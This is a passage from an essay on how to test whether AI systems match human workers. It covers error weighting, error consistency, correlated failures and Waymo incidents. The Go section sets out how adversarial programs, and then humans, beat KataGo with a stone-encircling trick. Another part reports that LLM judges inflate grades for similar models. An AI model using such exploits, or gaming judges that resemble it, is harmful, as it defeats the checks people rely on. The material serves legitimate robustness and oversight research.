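Researchers often choose weights for statistical reasons. Freitag and colleagues tried major weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling the systems apart. Wu and colleagues chose weights in a range where small changes left the top five models much the same. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* compared four sets of weights and found that 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings. Stable rankings are useful for a leaderboard, but they aren't evidence that a severe error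 does 10 or 25 times as much harm as a minor one.

A service could instead estimate the harm from what happens to patients. Suppose a minor error takes the equivalent of half a day of healthy life from a patient, a moderate error takes five days, and a death takes 20 years, or 7,300 days. If 1% of severe errors cause a death, the average severe error takes 73 days, 146 times as much as a minor one, and the AI does more harm than the staff. If fewer than about 1 in 400 cause a death, the severe weight falls below 37 and the AI does less harm. The choice of weights then depends partly on how often severe errors cause deaths, which doctors can investigate by following up missorted messages.

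Outcomes don't settle how bad half a day of worry is compared with half a day of pain, so people's judgments are also needed. One way to get them is to ask people how many moderate errors they would accept to prevent one severe error. It helps to ask about each pair of classes, because the answers may be inconsistent. Someone who says a severe error is as bad as 10 moderate ones, and a moderate error as bad as 10 minor ones, should also say a severe error is as bad as 100 minor ones. If they say 30, the interviewer should point out the conflict and let them reconsider, especially because 30 and 100 lead to opposite verdicts here.

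Doctors can better estimate an error's consequences, while patients can better say how much they would mind them. The developer shouldn't set the weights, because anyone who has seen the error counts can work out which weights would let the AI pass. The European Parliament's approach, in which the buyer publishes its weights in advance, avoids this problem. For a public health service, a regulator could do the same after consulting patients.

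### When the harm falls on different people

A weighted total lets errors that harm some patients be offset by avoiding errors that harm others. If a severe error counts 37 times as much as a minor one, an AI can make up for putting one more patient at risk of death by sparing 37 others a wasted hour.

This is easier to defend if all patients face the same risks when they send a message. With the AI, the chance of a severe error on each message rises from 5 to 12 in 10,000, while the chance of a lesser error falls from 195 to 88 in 10,000. People accept small risks of serious harm for everyday convenience, such as when they drive to a shop instead of walking. A patient could reasonably accept this trade too, and the weights then describe how one person would balance their own risks.

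The defence fails if the severe errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose that patients writing in a second language send 300 of the 10,000 messages, and all seven extra severe errors are among them. About one in 43 of their messages would then be handled with a severe error that the staff wouldn't have made, while everyone else would get a better service. The average patient's view of how to balance the risks doesn't justify this, because the average patient doesn't bear them.

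Some people reject the trade even when the risks are equal, because they think that no number of wasted hours can justify a death. They could require that the AI make at most as many severe errors as the staff, whatever its other results. The AI in the example would fail because it made 12 severe errors and the staff made 5. Taken literally, the rule would also reject an AI that prevented thousands of moderate errors and caused one extra severe error in ten years.

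A service could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum rate of severe errors and using weights to compare systems that stay within it. The maximum should apply separately to each group at particular risk. This combined approach still wouldn't account for the extra harm when many errors happen at once. But the service would have to decide openly how many more severe errors, if any, it would accept in return for fewer minor ones.

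## Errors on different cases and of unfamiliar kinds

An AI and the health service's staff could cause the same total severity-weighted harm but make errors on different messages. The AI could also make kinds of errors that no clerk would. The total shows neither difference, but both affect how many errors reach patients, because most checks depend on a second person noticing what the first one missed.

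### Measuring whether errors coincide

Error consistency is how far two decision makers are right and wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance would give. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors had long used to compare people who rate the same things. Both decision makers answer the same cases, and the calculation uses only whether each answer was right:

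κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that both got right or both got wrong. Chance agreement is what we would expect from two decision makers with the same accuracies, p₁ and p₂, whose errors had nothing to do with each other:

chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

A kappa of 0 means that errors coincide about as often as expected by chance, and a positive kappa means that they coincide more often. Correcting for chance matters because accurate decision makers agree on most cases anyway. Two decision makers that are each 95% accurate will agree on at least 90% of cases even if they never make an error on the same one, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*.

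If staff sort 98% of messages correctly and an AI sorts 99% correctly, chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9704. In 10,000 messages, the staff would make 200 errors and the AI 100, and by chance alone both would missort two of the same messages. The table shows how kappa rises with the number of messages that both missort.

| Messages that both missort | Observed agreement | Kappa |
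|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.00% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 97.04% | 0 |
| 12 | 97.24% | 0.07 |
| 51 | 98.02% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 99.00% | 0.66 |

Kappa can't exceed 0.66 here, because the staff make at least 100 errors on messages that the AI sorts correctly. It also can't fall far below zero, because errors this rare would hardly ever coincide by chance. A value near zero could therefore mean either that the errors are unrelated or that they never coincide. The test also has to be large, because in a sample of 1,000 messages, with about 20 staff errors and 10 AI errors, a single shared error would change kappa by about 0.07.

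Two nurses won't missort exactly the same messages either, so the AI's kappa with the staff means little until the service has measured how well the staff agree with one another.

### What people and image classifiers get wrong

The best evidence on error consistency comes from image recognition. In the 2020 study, people and 16 neural networks sorted the same altered pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, kappa was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. At the health service's accuracy levels, that is the difference between 51 and 12 shared errors. (The networks were far more consistent with one another, which matters when failures happen together.)

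Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain that led a ranking based largely on how well networks predict the activity of neurons in primates. Its kappa with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012. Evidently, a network can resemble people on one measure without making the same mistakes.

The 2021 study was much larger, with 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. By then the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, people did better than most models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12, models had overtaken people, but a large gap in error consistency remained, and it was no smaller for the more accurate models.

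Two models from that study show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, was far more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, was much closer to people in both accuracy and error consistency. A developer could have claimed parity for either model, but a hospital that replaced its staff with Noisy Student would have had to relearn which cases go wrong.

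*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) reanalysed the human data from the 2021 study. Earlier comparisons had often averaged over mild and severe distortions. The new analysis ranked every distortion by how much it reduced people's accuracy, and left out those so severe that people were only guessing. People were still more consistent with one another than with almost any model. On moderately distorted images, convolutional networks (the older design) made more human-like errors than vision transformers (a newer one), but on strongly distorted images the order reversed. Models trained on images and text together did well at both levels of distortion.

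Only four people saw each level of distortion, so the exact rankings may not replicate. Still, a certifier should be wary of error consistency measured on easy cases, because it may not hold on hard ones. Easy cases also produce too few errors to compare.

Low overlap isn't a general feature of AI. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared a statistical model with three professional jury consultants. The model and the consultants used the same questionnaires to predict which side each of 137 mock jurors would favour in a wrongful dismissal case. The model was correct for 112 jurors, and the consultants' majority vote was correct for 95.

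| | Consultants right | Consultants wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 91 | 21 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 21 |

These counts give a kappa of about 0.52. This is much higher than for images, probably partly because the model and the consultants had identical information, and some jurors' answers suggested the wrong verdict to any reader.

### Errors of a different kind

Kappa records only whether each answer was right, so it doesn't show what went wrong. An AI can make a familiar kind of mistake on a message that the staff would have sorted correctly, or a bizarre one on a message that they would have missorted too. Suppose the service also sends each message to a department:

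| | Familiar kind of error | Unfamiliar kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| On a message that staff also missort | The AI and a clerk both treat a vague complaint of tiredness as routine | A clerk sends a question about a rash to the wrong clinic, and the AI sends it to the billing office |
| On a message that staff sort correctly | The AI overlooks one line of a long message, as a tired clerk might | The AI marks a plain report of chest pain as routine because the patient misspelt a street name |

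Xu, Dickens and colleagues separated the two questions by adding a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two decision makers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The two measures can give different results. When the researchers greatly reduced the contrast of the images, people tended to fail on the same ones but gave different wrong answers. With one type of warping, people were less likely to fail on the same images, but when they did, they often gave the same wrong answer.

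On moderately distorted images, several models came close to people on misclassification agreement. When one of these models and a person both mislabelled an image, they chose the same wrong label almost as often as two people would. So a model can fail on different images from people and still make the kinds of mistakes people make.

Misclassification agreement covers only cases that the AI and the staff both got wrong. When the AI missorts a message that the staff sorted correctly, there is no human error to compare it with. An assessor could instead mix the AI's errors with the staff's, hide who made each one, and ask experienced nurses whether a colleague could plausibly have made it.

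### Why reviewers may miss unfamiliar errors

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that our checks are built around human error. For example, hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards, and casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, several times in the same area, and more often when they are tired. Someone who is out of their depth will often say so, so a supervisor can guess where to look.

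According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across topics than human mistakes and are stated as confidently as correct answers. A nurse who has learned to double-check complicated messages at the end of a night shift would see no reason to double-check a simple one that the AI sorted at noon.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a nurse reviews every sorted message and catches 80% of familiar errors but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. All of the staff's errors are familiar, and all of the AI's are unfamiliar:

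| | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| AI | 100 | 30% | 70 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the staff, but the number that reach patients is 75% higher. For that number to be no higher than the staff's, the nurse would have to catch at least 60% of the AI's errors.

In practice, some of the AI's errors would be familiar. If u is the share that are unfamiliar, the number left after review is 100 × (0.2 × (1 − u) + 0.7 × u), or 20 + 50u. The AI leaves fewer errors than the staff as long as u is below 40%. An assessor therefore needs to know what share of the AI's errors are unfamiliar and how often reviewers catch those unfamiliar errors, which parity tests don't normally measure.

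The 80% and 30% are invented, and Schneier and Sanders give no measured catch rates. The difference could even go the other way, since almost any reviewer would notice some of the strange AI errors they cite, such as chatbots telling people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. An unfamiliar error is dangerous when it looks like a normal answer, such as a routine label on a message that the reviewer only skims.

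They also acknowledge that people share some of AI's apparent oddities. Rewording a question may change a language model's answer, but it can also change people's answers in opinion polls. And some AI systems signal when they are likely to be wrong. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested 13 image classifiers and found that their accuracy rose steeply with their confidence scores. A reviewer of such a system could check the low-confidence answers first. Language models differ widely in how often they guess rather than decline to answer, so a certifier has to test how useful each model's warnings are.

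The health service could measure catch rates by planting errors. It would collect 100 real mistakes by the staff and 100 by the AI, matched for severity, and mix them into the nurses' normal work over several weeks. The nurses would know that the service sometimes does this, but not when. If they missed a planted error, someone would have to correct it before it affected a patient. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people who keep finding mistakes look harder. With 100 errors from each source, the service could tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 30%, since the 95% confidence intervals would extend about 8 points either side of the first and 9 points either side of the second.

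Other checks suit machines better than people. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers. Clerks wouldn't tolerate that much repetition. This method should catch errors that depend on the wording, but it won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

Liability for negligence also relies on expectations about human error, because it generally depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it. If a nurse approves a message that a tired clerk has plainly misread, a court can compare the nurse's conduct with normal practice. If the AI makes a mistake that nobody has seen before, the nurse and the service could both argue that they could not have foreseen it, and the patient might struggle to hold anyone responsible.

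### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

The clearest example of an unfamiliar error comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Go programs have outplayed the best people since 2016. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

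The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and keeps rating its position highly until it loses the stones. The attacker isn't good at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it.

People can copy the attacking program's method, which it found by playing more than a million games against KataGo. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* reports that Kellin Pelrine used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describes him as an amateur one level below the top amateur ranking. Once learned, the method works without a computer, and Wang and colleagues report that their Go expert used it to beat a range of superhuman programs.

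KataGo would pass almost any parity test based on ordinary games. Its weakness hardly matters until an opponent looks for it, but an opponent who does can win nearly every game. This example shows less about other work, because most patients aren't trying to defeat the service that sorts their messages, though some would have a reason to try. If patients learned that a certain phrase always got a message marked urgent, many would start using it, and the AI's error rate on the old mix of messages would no longer apply.

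KataGo's developers began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting program and tried two further defences. The first was to alternate for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. The researchers then trained new attackers against each version. The 27% result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research institute FAR.AI. With more search steps, the program looks further into the game before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 steps to play at a superhuman level.

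| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on examples of the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

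The defences made attacks harder and worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker. But new attackers kept winning with variations on the same trick, often using a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat. One of them also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The latest version tested was from May 2024, so these tests don't show how well today's Go programs would resist.

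The variations differed mainly in the size and shape of the ring and the stones inside it. People find them similar and about equally easy to defend against, and Tseng and colleagues note that anyone can explain the defence to a novice. KataGo was trained on many examples and still lost to new versions. A supervisor who corrects a clerk can usually expect the clerk to apply the lesson to similar messages, but a developer can't assume that a corrected AI will do the same. A certifier should therefore commission a new search for failures after each fix instead of only retesting the cases that failed.

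### When different errors are an advantage

Low overlap between the AI's errors and the staff's can be a problem, but it also makes a second opinion more useful. If the AI and the staff never missort the same message, at least one of them sorts each message correctly.

Suppose the staff and the AI each sort every message as routine or urgent without seeing the other's answer. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose also that a senior nurse settles each disagreement and picks the right answer 90% of the time.

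| Messages that both missort | Disagreements | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30 |
| 50 | 200 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 |

If the nurse and the AI share no errors, the team leaves 30 errors, compared with 100 for the AI alone. If they share 100 errors, the team does worse than the AI alone, because the AI is right in every disagreement and the nurse can only introduce mistakes. Emanuel and colleagues expected this situation when they argued that physicians would worsen the work of an AI that outperforms them. In this example, the team beats the AI as long as the nurse and the AI share fewer than 88 errors.

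This arrangement can also catch unfamiliar errors, because a clerk working independently only has to sort the message correctly and doesn't have to recognise that something is wrong with the AI's answer, as a nurse checking it would. However, the service still pays its staff to sort all 10,000 messages and pays a nurse to settle up to 300 disagreements a day.

Liu and colleagues measured the potential gain on small photographs of animals and vehicles. One of their classifiers was 85.0% accurate, and one set of human answers was 81.9% accurate. At least one of the two was right in 95.8% of cases, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have been 95.8% accurate. Pairing the classifier with a second, more accurate one raised this limit only to 92.3%. The human answers were more useful, despite being less accurate than the second classifier, because their errors overlapped less with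 the first classifier's. The figures imply a kappa of about 0.10 between the first classifier and the human answers.

No perfect referee exists, so Liu and colleagues also tried using the human answer whenever the classifier's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points to 90.1%, a little under half of the possible gain. The rule worked because the classifiers, though more accurate than people overall, were less accurate than people on the pictures where their confidence was low. But the best classifier in the study reached 90.0% by itself, so a buyer could have gained about as much by choosing that classifier. Adding human answers raised its accuracy too, by 2.7 points.

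The jury study shows the opposite case. A perfect referee choosing between the consultants and the model would have been right about 116 jurors, only four more than the model alone, and would have had to find those four among 25 disagreements. Murthy and colleagues also tested a slightly weaker model, which was right about 109 jurors. The consultants were right about 10 of the jurors it got wrong, so a perfect referee could have reached 119 with that pair. The weaker model might therefore have been the better partner, though a difference of three jurors in 137 could easily be chance.

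Calculations like these assume that the people and the AI answer separately, but members of real teams influence each other. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites research in which improving an AI's accuracy when working alone reduced the team's performance, because people found it harder to predict when the more complex system would be wrong. It also cites a study in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. In another study it cites, however, people and AI together reached accuracies of 89% to 96% when assessing systematic reviews of research, better than either alone.

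Low overlap between human and AI errors is therefore a reason to test a team, but it isn't evidence that the team will succeed. The argument for complementary errors holds when the team, working as it would on the job, causes less weighted harm than the better of its two members. Beating only the people isn't enough, because the AI alone might have beaten them by more. The team also needs a usable signal of which member to trust, such as a confidence score or a disagreement between independent answers.

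Any parity claim based on such a test applies to the team, not to the AI alone. If the health service later stopped having staff sort messages independently, to save money, the AI would still make 100 errors a day, but there would be no disagreements to show which messages it had sorted wrongly.

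## Failures that happen together

The AI's errors can coincide with one another as well as with the staff's. Suppose patients start writing about a new drug whose name resembles that of a harmless vitamin. One clerk may confuse the two for a morning, until a colleague notices. If the AI confuses them, it can missort every message about the drug until somebody changes the AI. This is called correlated failure, which means that failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

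### Why copies of one model fail together

A health service may run dozens of copies of its AI at once, and a robotaxi company may run thousands. The copies have far more in common than a group of employees does:

- They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers. A message that one copy misreads will usually defeat the others too.
- They often receive similar inputs at the same time. A flu outbreak or a faulty web form changes hundreds of messages on one day, and a power cut changes every junction in a district.
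- They take the same updates, so a mistake in a new version can reach all of them within days.
- They depend on the same suppliers, such as a data centre or a team of remote helpers. If a neighbouring hospital licenses the same model, it may be in trouble on the very day that the service wants to send it the overflow.

### How correlation changes the number of errors in a day

Let n be the number of messages in a day, p the chance of missorting each one, and r the correlation between errors on any two of them. If r is 0, an error on one message makes an error on another no more likely. If r is 1, the AI gets either every message right or every message wrong. The variance of the day's errors, which is the square of their standard deviation, is:

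variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Each message contributes p × (1 − p), and each pairing of two messages adds r times as much. 10,000 messages form almost 100 million pairings (counting each in both directions), so even a tiny r has a large effect.

The staff average 200 errors a day. If their errors are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196 and the standard deviation is 14, so they make between 170 and 230 errors on nearly every day. The AI averages 100 errors a day. With a correlation of r = 0.01 between its errors, the variance is 99 × 100.99, or about 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 100. Even this small correlation means that once the AI has missorted one message, the chance that it missorts any other given message that day doubles from 1% to 2%.

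Suppose the service can find and repair 250 missorted messages a day. To estimate how often errors exceed that limit, we need the whole distribution, not just its variance. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each day has its own error rate and messages within a day are missorted independently at that rate. Under this model, the staff exceed 250 errors on about 0.025% of days, or once in 11 years. The AI makes half as many errors on average but exceeds 250 on about 8% of days, or 30 days a year.

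| Correlation between the AI's errors | Standard deviation | Days with more than 250 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | practically none |
| 0.0001 | 14 | practically none |
| 0.001 | 33 | about 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 8% |

On about one day in ten, the AI makes 10 errors or fewer, which the staff never manage. These good days don't help the patients whose messages arrive on a bad one, because the service can't carry unused repairs over to later days.

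### When bunched errors do more harm

If each error does the same harm no matter how many others occur that day, correlation between errors doesn't change the average harm, and the AI does less harm because it makes fewer errors on average. Correlation raises the average harm when harm grows faster than the number of errors. This happens when repairs are limited, because the first 250 errors do little harm and the rest reach patients. The AI would leave about 3,000 errors a year unrepaired, and the staff would leave less than one.

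It also matters how much faster harm grows than the number of errors. Suppose harm rises with the square of the day's errors, so that twice as many errors do four times the harm. Average harm is then the variance of daily errors plus the square of their mean, which is about 40,200 for the staff and 20,000 for the AI. The AI still does about half as much harm on average, despite its bad days. An assessor therefore has to find out what fails when many errors happen on the same day, and how many errors it takes.

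Bunching can even help. A day with 500 errors is hard to overlook, whereas five extra errors a day might go unnoticed for years.

### Whether the staff's errors are independent

The comparison above assumed that the staff's errors are independent, which makes the staff look better than they are. Nurses who trained together and follow the same guideline will share its mistakes, and everyone sorts worse when half the team is off sick. If the correlation between the staff's errors were 0.001, a tenth of the AI's, the standard deviation of their daily error count would rise from 14 to 46. They would make more than 250 errors on about 14% of days, more often than the AI.

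The staff would still leave fewer errors unrepaired, about four a day on average compared with about eight for the AI. The AI would also make more than 500 errors on two or three days a year, which the staff would practically never do. But the comparison is now much closer, and it depends on a correlation that few employers have any reason to measure.

The service can estimate r from its own records. If the staff's daily error count had a standard deviation of 20, rather than the 14 expected if errors were independent, its variance would be about twice as large as expected and r would be about 0.0001. The service would first have to allow for days with more messages than usual. The same method works for the AI, but it has a serious gap, because a year of records without a faulty update doesn't show what a faulty update would do.

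### How many judges a panel is worth

Correlation also reduces the value of asking several judges the same question. Here r is the correlation between two judges' errors on the same cases, rather than between errors on different messages. If n judges are equally good, averaging their answers removes as much error as averaging this number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

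Five nurses whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 2.8, independent nurses. The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, so with r = 0.2 even a thousand nurses count as fewer than five independent ones.

The formula applies to test cases too. With r = 0.01, 10,000 messages from a single day give about as precise an estimate of the AI's average error rate as 99 independent messages would, so testers should spread a test over many days.

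For copies of one language model, r can be very high. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another on two-option questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Using 40 copies brought no improvement.

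Part of the cause was the training that makes chatbots more helpful by teaching a model to prefer the better of two answers. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. It also raised the large version's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a developer would have good reason to use it despite the higher correlation. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

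### Whether different models fail independently

A service that buys its second opinion from another company reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the same study, models from four different families had an error correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered incorrectly. It covered 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, and 349 models on about 12,000 questions from another.

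| | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. But one pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that extends error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gave to every option. If the trend continues, models will become less useful as backups for each other as they improve. But some of the trend could come from mistakes in the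 tests' reference answers, because good models that all give the right answer are marked wrong together when the reference answer is wrong.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as machines. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by estimating each question's most tempting wrong answers from the other models in the study. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed together more than this stricter baseline predicted.

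Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They took the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a file-compression program could shrink two models' replies when it compressed them together instead of separately. A large saving means the texts share many patterns. Pairs with less in common tended to share fewer failures on the benchmarks, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216. Excess shared failure, on a scale where 0 is chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. A buyer could use the method to shortlist a backup model, and should then test both models on the buyer's own cases.

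Forecasting gives a higher figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This correlation probably overstates how far the models share weaknesses, because some of it reflects how unpredictable the events were. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would make the same error on every question, so their errors would be perfectly correlated.

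### What shared errors do to checks and applicants

Many developers now use one model to grade another, which inflates grades when both models make the same error and the judge marks the wrong answer correct. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 10 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. A certifier who uses an AI judge should therefore check its marks against known correct answers for each model under test.

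Shared errors can also exclude the same people everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too, so error can't explain the whole 20%. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has few other employers to try.

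### Who has measured people

These studies mostly compare models with one another and offer less evidence about people. Spiro puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from research published in 2014, not from the same 568 questions. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. In the image-recognition research described earlier, people's errors coincided much more often than chance would predict.

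Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on the site that Spiro studied tended to err on the same topics as the models later did. This suggests that the models learned some human biases from their training data, but the comparison covers only five topics.

Nurses sorting messages and doctors renewing prescriptions share textbooks, guidelines and often teachers, but none of this gives a figure for how correlated errors are within either group. A parity claim that covers correlated failure needs that figure. The developer could have several nurses and several copies of the AI sort the same difficult messages, then report how correlated errors are among the nurses and among the copies.

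### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets. Many stopped at dark traffic lights, and some blocked traffic for a long time.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The requests queued up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small.

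Such a queue can appear suddenly, as a simple calculation shows. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars that February. Suppose each car normally needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then 30 agents are busy on average, and the number will almost never reach 50. If a blackout makes 800 of the cars need help 10% of the time, those cars alone need 80 agents on average. The percentages are invented, but they show how a team with more than twice the agents it usually needs can still be too small.

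*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's figures of 829 cars operating in the outage area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these stops, but in the other 64 or so, someone may have had to retrieve it. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

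The agency noted that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout in its records, because the blackout also jammed the streets with human drivers. Waymo cautioned in its filing that a car that stopped and received remote help might not have needed the help.

Critics blamed the company's planning more than the cars. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, called it an "operational management failure", Fortune (2025) reported. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), that "California loses power all the time". Both wanted extra permit requirements for operators whose fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness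 During Crises*. Koopman worried most about an earthquake, when hundreds of stalled cars could block ambulances and evacuation routes.

Drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but cars stopped at many junctions at once can close a route, so the harm grows faster than the number of failures. Crash rates, the usual basis for comparing Waymo with human drivers, would hardly reflect this harm because they don't count cars that stall without crashing.

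### The school-bus recall

An update had given all the cars the same fault a few months before the blackout gave many of them the same difficult input. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses. A software release on August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

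Waymo's cars share software, so one incident is evidence about the whole fleet. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it noted that the cars were driving about two million miles a week and inferred from a single incident that earlier ones were likely. One person passing a bus would not have justified that conclusion about human drivers.

### Fixing a fault everywhere at once

Defenders of automation can reply that shared software also spreads corrections. Waymo began sending out the school-bus fix on November 5 and had updated every affected car by November 17. No authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers in 12 days and expect all of them to remember the lesson. Restrictions can spread even faster. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather on April 20, 2026, the same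 day one of its empty cars drove into a flooded road.

This is an advantage over people, but someone has to notice the fault first. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident. The fix also has to work. Officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by late November 2025, and The Washington Times reported that five came after Waymo told the school district it had updated the software. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

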